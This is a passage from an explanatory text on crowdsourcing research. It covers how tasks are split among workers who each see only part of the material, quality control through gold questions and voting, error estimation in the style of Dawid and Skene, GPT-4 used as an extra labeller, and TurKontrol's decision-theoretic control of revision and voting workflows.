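| Puzzles in which one answer affects the next | Several separate sequences, then continue the best | Weak: a proposal based on sequences that got stuck |

For puzzles, Little and colleagues proposed starting several sequences in parallel and continuing only the most promising one. With sixteen workers, a requester could run four sequences of three people and give the best result to the remaining four. An early misreading would then spoil one sequence instead of the whole job, if someone could tell which one had gone wrong. For text, a program can also estimate after each round whether another round is worth paying for.

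A requester can test the sequential and parallel processes on their own task, since the programs differ mainly in whether they show each worker the previous answer. At 37 cents per description, testing both on a dozen photographs would cost about $9, plus the cost of rating the results. Thirty photographs were barely enough to detect a half-point difference, so a trial with a dozen would detect only a large one.

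## Combining pieces when no worker sees the whole

A worker improving a photo description can read all of it first, but nobody can read a novel, a police file or a hundred travel tips in the few minutes a microtask lasts. Each worker sees only part of the material but needs the rest to judge whether a scene matters to the plot or whether two categories overlap. Soylent's mismatched cuts within one sentence had the same cause on a smaller scale.

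### How a decisive clue can look trivial

Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, had workers judge which passages matter most in *Hard Feelings*, a short story by Barbara D'Amato. Two police officers, Bennis and Figueroa, enter a burning apartment, and their superiors later suspect them of leaving a man there to die. Figueroa says the man's forehead was cold, so he was already dead. Bennis says he was still warm. Four workers who each saw one passage might judge them like this:

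| Passage | What it seems to be about |
|---|---|
| Outside, Bennis slaps handfuls of snow on a man whose clothes have caught fire. | First aid |
| Figueroa crawls through the apartment, touching the hot wall to find her way. | How she got through the smoke |
| Both officers touch a man lying on the floor. | The discovery of a victim |
| The officers disagree about whether he was warm. | One of them is lying |

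Neither Bennis nor Figueroa is lying. The snow had chilled his hand and the wall had heated hers, so the same skin felt warm to him and cold to her. Any worker who was asked to cut one passage and had not seen the others could reasonably choose the snow.

Giving each worker several passages helps only if linked passages go to the same worker. Suppose a file has 15 documents and each worker reads three. If a program assigns them at random, two linked documents reach the same worker one time in seven, and three linked documents one time in 91. To make sure that some worker reads each possible pair, the requester needs 35 groups instead of five, so seven workers have to read each document. Even then, workers see only 35 of the 455 possible sets of three.

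### Building categories from small comparisons

No worker needs an overview in Cascade because a program compiles one from the workers' answers. Chilton, Little and colleagues (*Cascade*, 2013) used it to build taxonomies, or hierarchies of categories, from replies to open questions on the website Quora.

Their earlier designs failed. When workers took turns improving one taxonomy, it soon grew too large to read in a short task, and the workers could not tell what to do next. When workers compared categories with each other, some thought "air travel" meant the same as "flying" and others thought it was broader. When workers saw eight to ten items and had to name categories that fitted at least two, they chose vague ones such as "good tips".

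The final version avoids these problems by having workers compare categories only with individual items. It uses three small tasks:

1. A worker sees eight items and suggests a category for each. Five workers do this for every item.
2. A worker sees one item with its suggested categories and picks the best. Five workers vote, and any category with two votes survives.
3. A worker sees one item with up to seven surviving categories and marks all that fit. Again, five workers vote.

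Workers tended to mark at least one category even when none fitted well, so the third task has two rounds. Categories that get at least two votes for an item go into the second round together, where they need four votes out of five.

The program now has a record of which items belong to which categories. It drops categories with only one item, deletes near-duplicates, and puts a category under a larger one if they share more than 75 percent of the smaller one's items. For example, if "flights" has eight tips and "air travel" has twenty, and seven tips are in both, the shared tips make up 88 percent of "flights" but only 35 percent of "air travel", so the program makes "flights" a subcategory of "air travel".

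This rule can place one category under another because their items overlap, even when their meanings don't fit that hierarchy. In a taxonomy of advice on side projects, the program put "commitment" under "prioritizing" because most tips about one also concerned the other. Across the taxonomies, Chilton and colleagues counted an average of 18.5 structural errors per 100 categories, including duplicates and wrong or missing subcategories. They did not report a similar count for taxonomies made by experts, so the figure has no baseline.

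The researchers compared Cascade's category names with those of four information architects, who organise content professionally. On average, 50 percent of Cascade's categories matched a category from at least one expert, while 55 percent of an expert's categories matched one from another expert. The comparison slightly favours Cascade because its categories could match those of any of four experts, while an expert's could match those of only three. The researchers also decided for themselves which categories matched.

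| List | Items | Cascade | Average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing your own writing | 22 | $35, 7.9 hours | $35, 1.4 hours |
| Side projects | 67 | $109, 16.2 hours | $65, 2.6 hours |
| Travel | 100 | $224, 16.5 hours | $71, 2.1 hours |

On the shortest list, both methods cost about $1.60 per item. On the longest, the expert's cost fell to 71 cents and Cascade's rose to $2.24. An expert who has understood the first fifty tips can place the next fifty quickly, but Cascade's workers start afresh each time. Most of their work is in the third task. The first 32 items typically produce about 48 surviving categories, or 1,536 item-category pairs to check. With seven categories per task and five workers on each, that takes about 1,100 tasks. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation*, later did this step with less than a tenth of the labour.

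Cascade's advantage is its potential speed. Chilton and colleagues estimated that it could finish in five minutes if enough people worked at once, but they did not run it that fast.

### Searching before sorting

A worker who happens to receive very similar items may create categories that are too narrow for the whole collection. Alloy, a system by Chang, Kittur and Hahn (2016), lets workers sample and search the collection before they name categories and pick examples. A machine-learning program uses the examples to sort most of the remaining items, and workers sort those it classifies with low confidence. Sampling and searching give workers a wider view of the collection, and the program saves money because people no longer have to judge every item.

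Searching works better for finding items in a category than for finding hidden clues. Someone who finds a tip about airport security can easily search for more, but a reader who does not know that a mention of snow is a clue has no reason to search for "snow".

Kittur's group also built the Knowledge Accelerator, which had workers answer questions such as "How do I unclog my bathroom drain?" by clipping passages from web pages, grouping them by topic and turning them into an article. Evaluators rated the articles, which cost $100 each, above most leading web pages. These ratings are weak evidence that splitting the work was a good idea, because the crowd could draw on existing pages, giving its articles an advantage over any single page. Testing that would have required paying one person $100 to read the same sources and write an article for comparison.

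The price is easier to justify if many people read the result. An article that costs $100 and helps a thousand readers costs ten cents per reader. In Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition*, Kittur said the long-term goal is to capture some of what each person learns so that later people can learn faster.

### Passing summaries up and back down

Verroios and Bernstein had workers summarise long texts by building a summary of the whole from summaries of its parts. They split the story *Hard Feelings* into 29 passages, and workers summarised four neighbouring passages at a time. Other workers voted for the best summary of each group and combined three groups into a broader summary, until one summary covered the whole story. Four workers did each task.

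New workers then read the summaries that led from the whole story down to one part of it, described the most important event in each piece of that part, and rated its importance from 1 to 7. The program scaled the ratings so that no scene could score higher than its subplot. If a subplot had an importance of 0.5 and a worker rated its three scenes 3, 3 and 6, the scenes received 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

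The researchers tested this on the story and on a 104-minute film, and compared the highest-rated scenes with those chosen by four experienced freelancers. For selections of up to eight scenes from the film, the method matched the freelancers' choices 200 to 300 percent better than workers who each saw only four consecutive scenes did. On the story, the gain was about 50 percent.

When choosing six scenes, workers who had seen everything did no better than the context tree on the film, as far as the test could detect, but did significantly better on the story. Another group saw the top-level summary but skipped the downward phase. Their choices were about as good as the full method's on the story, but worse on the film, where the summary left out more of the plot.

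These comparisons rest on only two works and one set of summaries for each. The researchers collected ten ratings per piece and analysed all 210 ways of choosing four of them. This analysis shows how much the results depend on who rates the pieces, but not how well the method would work on another story or with other summaries of the same one.

The context tree put the snow, the hot wall and the explanation among its five most important passages, as the freelancers did. It probably helped that the story includes the solution to its mystery. Near the end, Figueroa demonstrates the effect with cups of hot and cold water, so the top-level summary could mention it and later workers could see why the snow mattered. If a police file contained the same clues without an explanation, the first worker to summarise the rescue might leave out the snow, and nobody higher in the tree would see it.

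The method was also expensive:

| Method | Film | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who each see four passages | $60 | $22 |
| Four workers who each see everything | $80 | $40 |
| Context tree | $210 | $70 |
| Four experienced freelancers who each see everything | $160 | $80 |

For both works, a requester could have paid four MTurk workers to read or watch the whole thing and gotten similar or better results for less money than the context tree. For the film, even the freelancers were cheaper than the context tree.

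Longer works would not reverse this. Suppose a text has *n* passages that take *T* minutes each, and *r* workers do each task. Having *r* people see every passage once takes *Trn* minutes. Verroios and Bernstein estimate that a context tree takes

2*Trn* + 3*Tr*(*n* − 1)/(*b* − 1),

where *b* is the number of pieces that workers combine at a time. With *b* = 4, that is about three times the labour, however long the text is. What the tree limits is the amount that any one person has to read. This could make it worthwhile for a 2,000-page book, which few MTurk workers would finish, but the researchers did not try one.

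Their largest test was a puzzle with 462,400 words in a grid. Related words formed numbers and letters, which in turn formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward phase, most of the player's racket and torso were missing. They became much clearer after workers saw the rough picture and went back to rate the pieces. The researchers didn't try any other method on the puzzle, so the test shows only that the approach can work at that size.

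### Mysteries in scattered documents

Li, Luther and North (2018) tested in *CrowdIA* whether crowds could find a connection that no single document explains. Workers select relevant documents, extract facts, sort the facts into profiles of suspects or places, choose the most likely profile, and write up the answer. Where possible, the program gives each worker documents that mention the same people or places, which makes links easier to notice than in a random group.

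In the easiest of three mysteries, someone had trampled a flower bed on a dry day, just after its owner had watered it. In another document, one of three girls had muddy shoes. The workers named the right girl, although they left out of their list of facts the dry weather, which made other sources of mud less likely. A single worker did each step and could see all the material relevant to it, so this mystery hardly tested splitting the documents.

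The second mystery had nine documents about a murder, and 76 workers identified the killer. A second run produced the same answer. The researchers had helped by telling workers to sort the facts into means, motive and opportunity, which gave them an outline of what a solution needs.

The third was a fictional terrorist plot, adapted from training material for intelligence analysts. Thirteen documents contained clues to the target, the New York Stock Exchange. The 135 workers made some useful connections, such as linking a fire at a carpet shop, reported in one document, to explosives there, reported in another. But nobody extracted the fact that one of the terrorists worked at the stock exchange. In the final round, the stock exchange lost by one vote to North Bergen, New Jersey, where the terrorists had stored the bomb.

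A run of the second or third mystery cost about $50. Li, Luther and North did not compare CrowdIA with one person reading everything, or with several people each reading everything and then voting. One person could have read all thirteen short documents, although other research suggests that this plot is hard even for a committed analyst.

### How much each worker should see

Li, Manns and colleagues (2019), in *Dropping the Baton?*, looked for the points where clues got lost. They used a version of the terrorist plot with 15 documents, ten of them relevant, and gave workers one, three, or all of the items per task.

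| | One item | Three items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who judged relevance | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| Relevant documents kept, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Facts extracted | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Relevant documents ignored when extracting facts | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Target chosen | An apartment in Queens | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |

Seeing more documents helped workers recognise relevant ones. Two documents referred to the terrorists by aliases that another document explained. Workers who saw one document at a time rejected both. Verroios and Bernstein had avoided this kind of problem by asking the requester for a standard name for each character, but an investigator may not know that two names belong to one person.

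Workers were worse at extracting facts when they had more documents. Those with three or more kept the document about the stock exchange but extracted no facts from it. The right amount of context seems to depend on the step. Li, Manns and colleagues recommend several documents for judging relevance, fewer for extracting facts, and more for comparing possible answers. These recommendations are tentative because so few people worked on the versions with more context. Two of the three who judged all the documents at once gave careless explanations.

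Li, Luther and North report that an earlier study, *Crowdlines* by Luther, Hahn and colleagues, found a clearer benefit from more context. Crowds in that study combined outlines from different sources. Workers who saw more information and received less guidance produced better results, and more of them finished the task. The two studies are compatible, because merging outlines is closer to comparing answers than to extracting facts.

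To measure the effect of earlier mistakes, Li, Manns and colleagues also gave some workers at each step correct material instead of the previous workers' output. In the last step, the worker with correct material wrote an account that connected all six key facts, while the worker with the crowd's material included only one. Later workers often dropped irrelevant facts that earlier workers had kept, but they could not recover a missing document or clue.

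### Going back with a new goal

To recover a lost clue, workers have to reread the documents with a better question in mind. After the final vote in the terrorist mystery, for example, someone could have asked workers to check the documents again for any suspect with a connection to the stock exchange. Li, Luther and North designed a way for an expert to point out a gap and send it back to the step where it arose, but they left testing it for later.

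Mechanical Novel, a system by Kim, Sterman and colleagues (2017), did something similar for short stories. Workers choose a goal for the whole story, revise individual scenes to meet it, then review the result and choose another goal. With a goal such as "make the sister's betrayal less sudden", someone working on an early scene knows what to change and why. In a field experiment, this process produced better stories than an ordinary iterative one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later adapted both Mechanical Novel and Cascade for language models.

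### Which kinds of context are worth paying for

Of these methods, showing workers a summary of the whole has the most direct evidence, because Verroios and Bernstein tested workers with and without one. A summary is expensive mainly when the crowd has to write it. If a synopsis already exists, or one person can read everything and write one, the requester can show it to every worker. At the prices in the experiment, one reader of *Hard Feelings* cost about $10, while having the crowd build its summary cost roughly $40. Verroios and Bernstein did not test this cheaper combination.

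Cascade's approach is promising when a program can work out the overview from simple matches, such as which tips fit which categories. It took more than six times as much labour as an expert, so it makes most sense when the result is urgent or no expert is available. A program has less information to use when assembling a plot, because no shared label links the snow to the warm forehead.

Giving workers several related documents adds little work if they would have read those documents anyway. It helped them judge relevance but also led them to skip facts. For a mystery short enough to read in an hour or two, the requester should first try paying a few people to read all of it.

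## Checking answers by voting and by estimating worker accuracy

Many steps in these workflows require a small judgment with a right answer, such as whether a document is relevant or whether a travel tip belongs under "air travel". The requester usually doesn't know the right answer. The cheapest way to improve such judgments is to redesign the task so that careless work is easy to spot.

### Questions that expose careless work

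Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, paid workers 5 cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article on a seven-point scale. In the first version of the task, workers also had to describe the improvements the article needed. Almost half of these comments were useless. Some workers wrote "None", and others pasted the same sentence for every article.

In the second version, workers first had to count the article's references, images and sections, and give four to six keywords that summarised it. The researchers compared both sets of ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators.

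| | First version | With checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, for 14 articles | 210 | 277 |
| Invalid written answers | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Kittur and colleagues suggest several reasons for the improvement. Workers could tell from the new questions that someone would check their answers, and faking a convincing answer took about as much effort as answering honestly. The questions also had workers look at features that the administrators considered when rating an article. The experiment cannot separate these effects. Eight people had produced 73 percent of the suspicious responses in the first version, so the result also depends heavily on whether a few such people turn up. Fourteen articles are too few to establish that the ratings themselves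 became more accurate.

The payment stayed at 5 cents while the median time rose, so a typical worker's hourly rate fell from $2 to about 73 cents.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a hidden test question with a known answer, such as reCAPTCHA's control word. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues describe giving workers a training period, then occasional gold questions mixed in with the real ones. The requester can warn or remove workers who get the gold questions wrong.

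A few gold questions cannot reliably separate good workers from bad ones. Suppose workers must get all five of five yes-or-no gold questions right. Someone who guesses at random has a 3 percent chance of passing, but someone who is right 90 percent of the time has a 41 percent chance of failing. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 14, the guesser passes 6 percent of the time and the good worker passes almost always.

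However, 20 gold questions cost as much as 20 real ones, and many workers leave early. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) describes an MTurk job in which many workers labelled only 20 items, the minimum. Testing each of them with another 20 gold questions would have doubled their work.

The answer key can also be wrong. Snow and colleagues asked ten workers what kind of president each of 177 passages referred to. The majority disagreed with the experts' answer only once, over a passage about the Egyptian president, whom the answer key listed as the head of a company. If the researchers had used that passage as a gold question, nine careful workers would have failed it.

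Gold questions can also help train workers when workers are shown how they did on them, an approach called *visible gold*. In *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help*, this approach made workers 7 percent more accurate at drawing boxes around objects in images.

### How much a majority vote helps

Gold questions test the workers, but even good workers make mistakes. To catch these, a requester can put each question to several people and take the majority answer. Suppose that an odd number of workers, *n*, answer a yes-or-no question independently, and that each is right with probability *p*. The chance that the majority is right is

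*q* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

added up over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* workers are right. With five workers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the chances that all five, exactly four and exactly three are right add up to

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837.

Taking the majority of five workers' votes raises accuracy from 70 to 84 percent. If each worker is right only 40 percent of the time, it lowers accuracy to 32 percent.

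| Each worker is right | Three votes | Five votes | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Extra votes help most when workers are moderately accurate. When workers are right 90 percent of the time, three votes remove most of the errors, and more votes add little. With more than two possible answers, voting can help even when workers are right less than half the time, as long as their wrong answers are spread over several options.

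### How many workers match an expert

Snow and colleagues had ten workers label each item in five language tasks and measured the effect of combining their answers. They collected 21,690 labels for less than $26. In one task, workers read 100 headlines and rated each for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines, and the researchers measured how closely each expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other five.

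Matching one expert took the combined ratings of four workers on average. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but the overall tone took five, joy seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short.

These numbers depend on how well the experts agreed with one another, as well as on the workers. On anger, an expert's ratings correlated at only 0.46 with those of the other experts, which was easy to match. On fear, the correlation was 0.71. The comparison also favors the workers because their ratings were averaged and the experts' were not.

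In another task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. The majority answer from ten workers was right 89.7 percent of the time, while experts had agreed with one another on 91 to 96 percent of items in parts of the same collection.

### When a second label is worth buying

Someone who needs labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, can pay for a second label on an old item or a first label on a new one. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared these options in *Get Another Label?* using 12 existing datasets. They simulated careless workers by replacing some of the correct labels with wrong ones.

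In one test, labels were right 60 percent of the time, and obtaining an item cost three times as much as labelling it once. An item with five labels therefore cost twice as much as an item with one, so the same budget covered only half as many items. Majority voting over five labels still produced better classifiers than single labels did on 11 of the 12 datasets, and tied on the other.

When new items were free, the choice between repeating labels and labeling new items depended on how accurate the labels were and how many items the requester already had. On a mushroom dataset, repeated labels were better with 100 items and 60 percent accuracy, but new items were better with 50 items and 80 percent accuracy.

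Most crowd workflows don't offer this choice. If a program has to decide whether to keep a particular rewritten sentence, labelling a different sentence doesn't help. The requester can only decide how many votes to buy, and a program can also decide this case by case.

### Giving better workers more weight

An ordinary majority vote counts everyone equally, even when some workers are much more accurate than others. Sheng and colleagues worked out when a majority vote of three workers with different accuracies is more reliable than the best worker alone. If the three are right 65, 70 and 75 percent of the time, their majority is right 78.5 percent of the time, more often than the best worker. If they are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, their majority is right only 78.8 percent of the time, so the requester would do better to ask only the best worker.

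A weighted vote avoids this problem. If a worker is right with probability *a*, whichever answer is correct, the best weight for their vote is

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)).

With natural logarithms, a worker who is right 80 percent of the time gets a weight of 1.39. Workers who are right 70 and 60 percent of the time get 0.85 and 0.41. These add up to less than 1.39, so the program chooses the best worker's answer even when the other two disagree with it. A worker who guesses gets a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

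Snow and colleagues tested a more detailed weighting that also adjusted for workers who favoured one answer. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on a task about the order of events. But they estimated each worker's accuracy from the experts' answers to 95 percent of the items, then tested the weights on the remaining 5 percent. A requester who already had that many expert answers would have little need for workers, and with a small set of gold questions the estimates would be rougher and the gain probably smaller.

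### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They were concerned with mistakes in patient records, but the method also suits crowd work. It gives each worker an error table, which shows how often they choose each possible answer when a given answer is correct. The documentation for one current version, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, describes two alternating calculations, one for the answers and one for the error tables. In practice, the program does the following:

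1. Guess the answer to every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each worker's error table.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate how likely each answer is for each item, which gives accurate workers more influence.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle. An item that is 70 percent likely to be a "yes" now counts as 0.7 of a "yes" and 0.3 of a "no".

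Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara each decide whether each of 200 emails is a complaint. The table shows the 100 emails for which the majority said "yes". The other 100 have the same pattern of answers, with every "yes" and "no" swapped.

| Ana | Ben | Cara | Emails | Chance of "yes" after one round | Final chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 21 | 87% | 90% |
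| Yes | No | Yes | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 13 | 68% | 38% |

Ana agrees with the majority on 87 of these emails, and Ben and Cara on 79 each. The program starts with these figures as their accuracies, so it still picks Ben and Cara's answer in the last row. But it now gives a lower probability that those 13 emails are complaints, which lowers its estimates for Ben and Cara in the next round. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure", and here it switches to Ana's answer in the seventh round. The estimates settle at 90 percent for Ana and 70 percent for the other two.

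The program can infer that Ana is more accurate because she agrees with each of Ben and Cara on 132 of the 200 emails, while Ben and Cara agree on only 116. If the three make mistakes independently, the best explanation is that Ana makes fewer.

In this example, each worker is equally accurate on complaints and on other emails, so one number is enough to describe their accuracy. The full error table is useful when accuracy differs between the two. A worker who says "yes" to every email gets every complaint right and every other email wrong. Their table shows this, so the program ignores their vote.

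### When workers make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that workers make mistakes independently and that every item is equally hard. Sheng and colleagues expected neither assumption to hold for real workers. Suppose workers are right 80 percent of the time on ordinary items but 30 percent of the time on misleading ones, which make up a fifth of the total. Their average accuracy is 70 percent, but five votes give 79 percent accuracy instead of the 84 percent expected if every item were equally hard. Eleven votes give 81 percent, and more would barely help because the majority is already wrong about most of the misleading items.

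Workers often share mistakes because they lack the same information, such as whom an alias referred to in the terrorist mystery. Unclear instructions can mislead everyone in the same way. Workers may also copy from the same software, as many of the Urdu translators probably did. Snow and colleagues noted that separate accounts might belong to one person, although this broke MTurk's rules.

Dawid and Skene's method can make shared errors worse because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If Ana, Ben and Cara label the same emails, but Ben and Cara both copy their answers from the same program, they outvote Ana whenever she disagrees. The method then rates Ben and Cara as perfect and counts every disagreement as Ana's error, however often the program is wrong.

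Gold questions can reveal a shared mistake only if they include the kind of item that causes it, so a requester who picks only obvious examples will miss the problem. It is safer to have an expert answer a random sample of the real items, including some on which all the workers agreed.

### GPT-4 as another voter

Early comparisons between crowd workers and language models often measured individual workers instead of a whole labelling process with quality control. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer test in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They had 415 MTurk workers classify 3,177 sentence segments from 200 scholarly articles. Using two versions of the task page, they collected 40 labels per segment, 127,080 in total, and combined the labels with eight algorithms.

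The crowd's best result was 81.5 percent accuracy, compared with 83.6 percent for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When the researchers added GPT-4's labels to the crowd's labels from the more advanced task page, two of the eight algorithms did better than GPT-4 alone, reaching 87.5 and 87.0 percent. They concluded that combining the labels can help when the crowd and the model are good at different things. This fits the arithmetic of voting, since a new voter adds most when its mistakes differ from everyone else's. But the other six algorithms did not beat GPT-4, so a requester would need some items with known answers to choose an algorithm.

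The two-point gap is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced GPT-4 and MTurk has closed. Workers who pass their tasks to language models also make it harder to know whether a crowd's answers are independent of a model's or of one another.

### Work with no single right answer

When five workers write five different summaries, no summary has a majority. Other workers can vote on the summaries instead, but the result depends on their judgment, and Soylent's voters let through almost half of the ungrammatical rewrites.

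A requester can average ratings, as Snow and colleagues did with the headlines. Averaging reduces random error, but it can hide a real difference of opinion. If 60 percent of readers find a joke funny and 40 percent find it offensive, the minority has not made a mistake. Dawid and Skene's method would treat the minority's answers as errors and give their votes on other jokes less weight. A requester who wants to know how readers will react should report both reactions.

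Kittur and colleagues recommend combining several signs of careless work when there is no right answer to check against. A very short working time or a repeated comment may have an innocent explanation, but the two together are more suspicious. The researchers also found the keyword question especially useful. Workers have to look at the article to think of keywords, and a checker can quickly see whether their choices are relevant, even though many different keywords can suit an article.

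A requester can apply the same idea to longer writing by asking checkers narrower questions. For a news story about a scientific paper, the requester might ask whether each claim appears in the paper and whether the story mentions each main result.

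## Deciding when another step is worth its cost

A requester who buys five votes on every question spends as much on the obvious cases as on the doubtful ones. A program can instead buy another vote or revision only when the expected improvement is worth more than the price. Researchers call this decision-theoretic control, after decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

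### The value of one more vote

Suppose that a worker has revised a photo description and that the program puts the chance that the new draft is better at 60 percent. If it stops now and keeps the new draft, it will be right 60 percent of the time. It could also pay a voter who is right 75 percent of the time, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Voter prefers the new draft | Voter prefers the old draft |
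|---|---|---|
| New draft is better | 45% | 15% |
| Old draft is better | 10% | 30% |

If the program follows the vote, it keeps the better draft 45 + 30 = 75 percent of the time. The vote is therefore worth buying if it costs less than 15 percent of the difference in value between the two drafts. If the better draft is worth 20 cents more, the program should pay up to 3 cents for the vote.

A vote has value only if it could change the decision. If the program had started with an estimate of 80 percent that the new draft was better, one vote against that draft would lower the estimate to 57 percent, and the program would still keep it. Two votes against would lower the estimate to 31 percent and reverse the choice. A program that bought a second vote only when the first went against the new draft would keep the better draft 86 percent of the time, using 1.35 votes on average. A program that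 calculated the value of only the next vote would get zero and stop too soon.

### How TurKontrol works

In *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (2010), Dai, Mausam and Weld applied this reasoning to the loop of revisions and votes that Little and colleagues had used for photo descriptions. At each point, their program, TurKontrol, can request another vote, request another revision, or stop and submit the better draft.

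To compare these actions, the program needs a number for quality. The researchers defined quality as the chance that an average, conscientious worker would fail to improve the draft, so 30 percent of such workers could improve a draft with a quality of 0.7. The program cannot observe this number, so it keeps a probability for each possible quality of the old and new drafts and updates these probabilities after every vote. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief.

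The model assumes that voters find it harder to choose between drafts of similar quality. If the two drafts have qualities *q* and *q′*, the difficulty of the vote is

*d* = 1 − |*q* − *q′*|ᴹ,

and the voter is right with probability

½ × (1 + (1 − *d*)ᵞ).

*M* is a constant for the task, and *γ* is larger for voters who make more errors. If the drafts are equally good, the difficulty is 1 and the voter can only guess.

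Suppose that *M* is 0.5, *γ* is 1 and the old draft has a quality of 0.50. The new one is equally likely to have any of three qualities:

| Quality of the new draft | Chance that a voter prefers it | Probability after a vote for it | Probability after a vote against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 30% | 18% | 54% |
| 0.54 | 60% | 35% | 31% |
| 0.86 | 80% | 47% | 15% |

Before the vote, the new draft's expected quality is 0.58. A vote in its favour raises this to 0.66, and a vote against lowers it to 0.48, in which case the program should keep the old draft. The draft that the program keeps has an expected quality of 0.588 with the vote and 0.580 without it.

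To decide whether a gain of 0.008 is worth paying for, the program needs a utility function, in which the requester sets a value for each level of quality. In a later experiment, the researchers valued a description at $25 times its quality. At that rate, the vote in this example is worth 20 cents, more than the one cent they paid voters.

TurKontrol makes the same kind of calculation for a revision, using a model of how revisions tend to change drafts at each level of quality. It evaluates sequences of two or three actions, takes the first action of the best sequence, and recalculates when the answer arrives.

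Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a Markov decision process, someone makes a series of choices, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. "Partially observable" means that the decision maker cannot see the state and has to infer it from clues. Here the state is the quality of the two drafts. A revision changes that state, but votes are only clues that the program uses to estimate it.

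### Results with simulated workers

Dai and colleagues first tested TurKontrol in simulations, with 10,000 runs per setting. A perfect description was worth 1,000 points, a revision cost 30 and a vote cost 10. They compared TurKontrol with TurKit's fixed loop, which kept revising until it had spent 400 points. TurKontrol did better at every level of worker accuracy, but the loop was a weak baseline because it often requested unnecessary revisions.

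The researchers also built a stronger fixed workflow, which used the average numbers of revisions and votes that TurKontrol had bought. TurKontrol's net utility, the value of the result minus the payments, was up to 19.7 percent higher than this workflow's when voting was easier than revising, and 25 percent higher in one setting where workers were equally error-prone at both. When workers were very inaccurate, TurKontrol also followed an almost fixed plan and had no real advantage.

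*POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing*, by Dai, Lin and colleagues (2013), added a simulation of yes-or-no questions. Choosing the number of votes case by case helped most on questions of medium difficulty, where workers sometimes agreed quickly and sometimes did not, and helped little on very easy or very hard ones. In two tests of the revision workflow, treating every worker as average reduced TurKontrol's utility by less than 5 percent. Most of its advantage in those settings therefore came from tracking the drafts rather than individual workers.

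The simulated workers made errors according to the same formulas that TurKontrol used to predict them. These tests show that the planning works if the model is right, but not that the model describes real people.

### Results on Mechanical Turk

For *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Dai, Mausam and Weld estimated the model's numbers from real work. They spent $4.50 on votes about 20 pairs of photo descriptions and $16.50 on revisions of ten descriptions. According to Dai and colleagues, the average quality after a revision was about

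0.35 + 0.34*q*,

where *q* is the quality before it. A description with a quality of 0.2 would rise to 0.42 on average, while one with a quality of 0.8 would fall to 0.62. The break-even point is about 0.53. Early revisions therefore usually help even if nobody checks them, but once a description is fairly good, the program needs votes to reject the many revisions that make it worse.

The researchers then had TurKontrol and TurKit's fixed loop each produce descriptions of 40 new photographs. Both averaged about 46 cents per description, and 655 workers took part.

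| | TurKontrol | Fixed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality, as scored by other workers | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Votes per revision | 2.32 | about 2.45 |
| Revisions needed to average 0.67 | 6.25 | 8.76 |

If the two methods were equally good, a difference in quality this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. Dai and colleagues wrote that the fixed loop needed 28.7 percent more money to match TurKontrol's quality, but 8.76 revisions is 40 percent more than 6.25. Their figure seems to be the saving from using TurKontrol, since 6.25 is 28.7 percent less than 8.76.

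The two methods used similar numbers of votes but at different times. TurKontrol requested none after the first two revisions and more in later rounds. For a photograph of the actor Gene Hackman in the film *The Conversation*, it collected six unanimous votes on the sixth revision, and its final description correctly said he was looking at a hidden tape recorder. The fixed loop collected three votes at the same stage and probably chose the wrong draft. Its final description incorrectly said the man was wondering how to repair a toilet.

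A much simpler program might have achieved a good part of this gain by skipping the first two rounds of voting and spending the money on later rounds. The researchers did not test such a schedule. Even the stronger fixed workflow in their simulations used the same number of votes in every round.

TurKontrol's savings also have to cover the $21 spent on training data. At the prices and voting rates in the experiment, the fixed loop would cost about 65 cents per description to reach the quality that TurKontrol reached for 46 cents. Recovering the training cost would therefore take a little over 100 descriptions, not counting the researchers' time.

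### Switching to another way of asking

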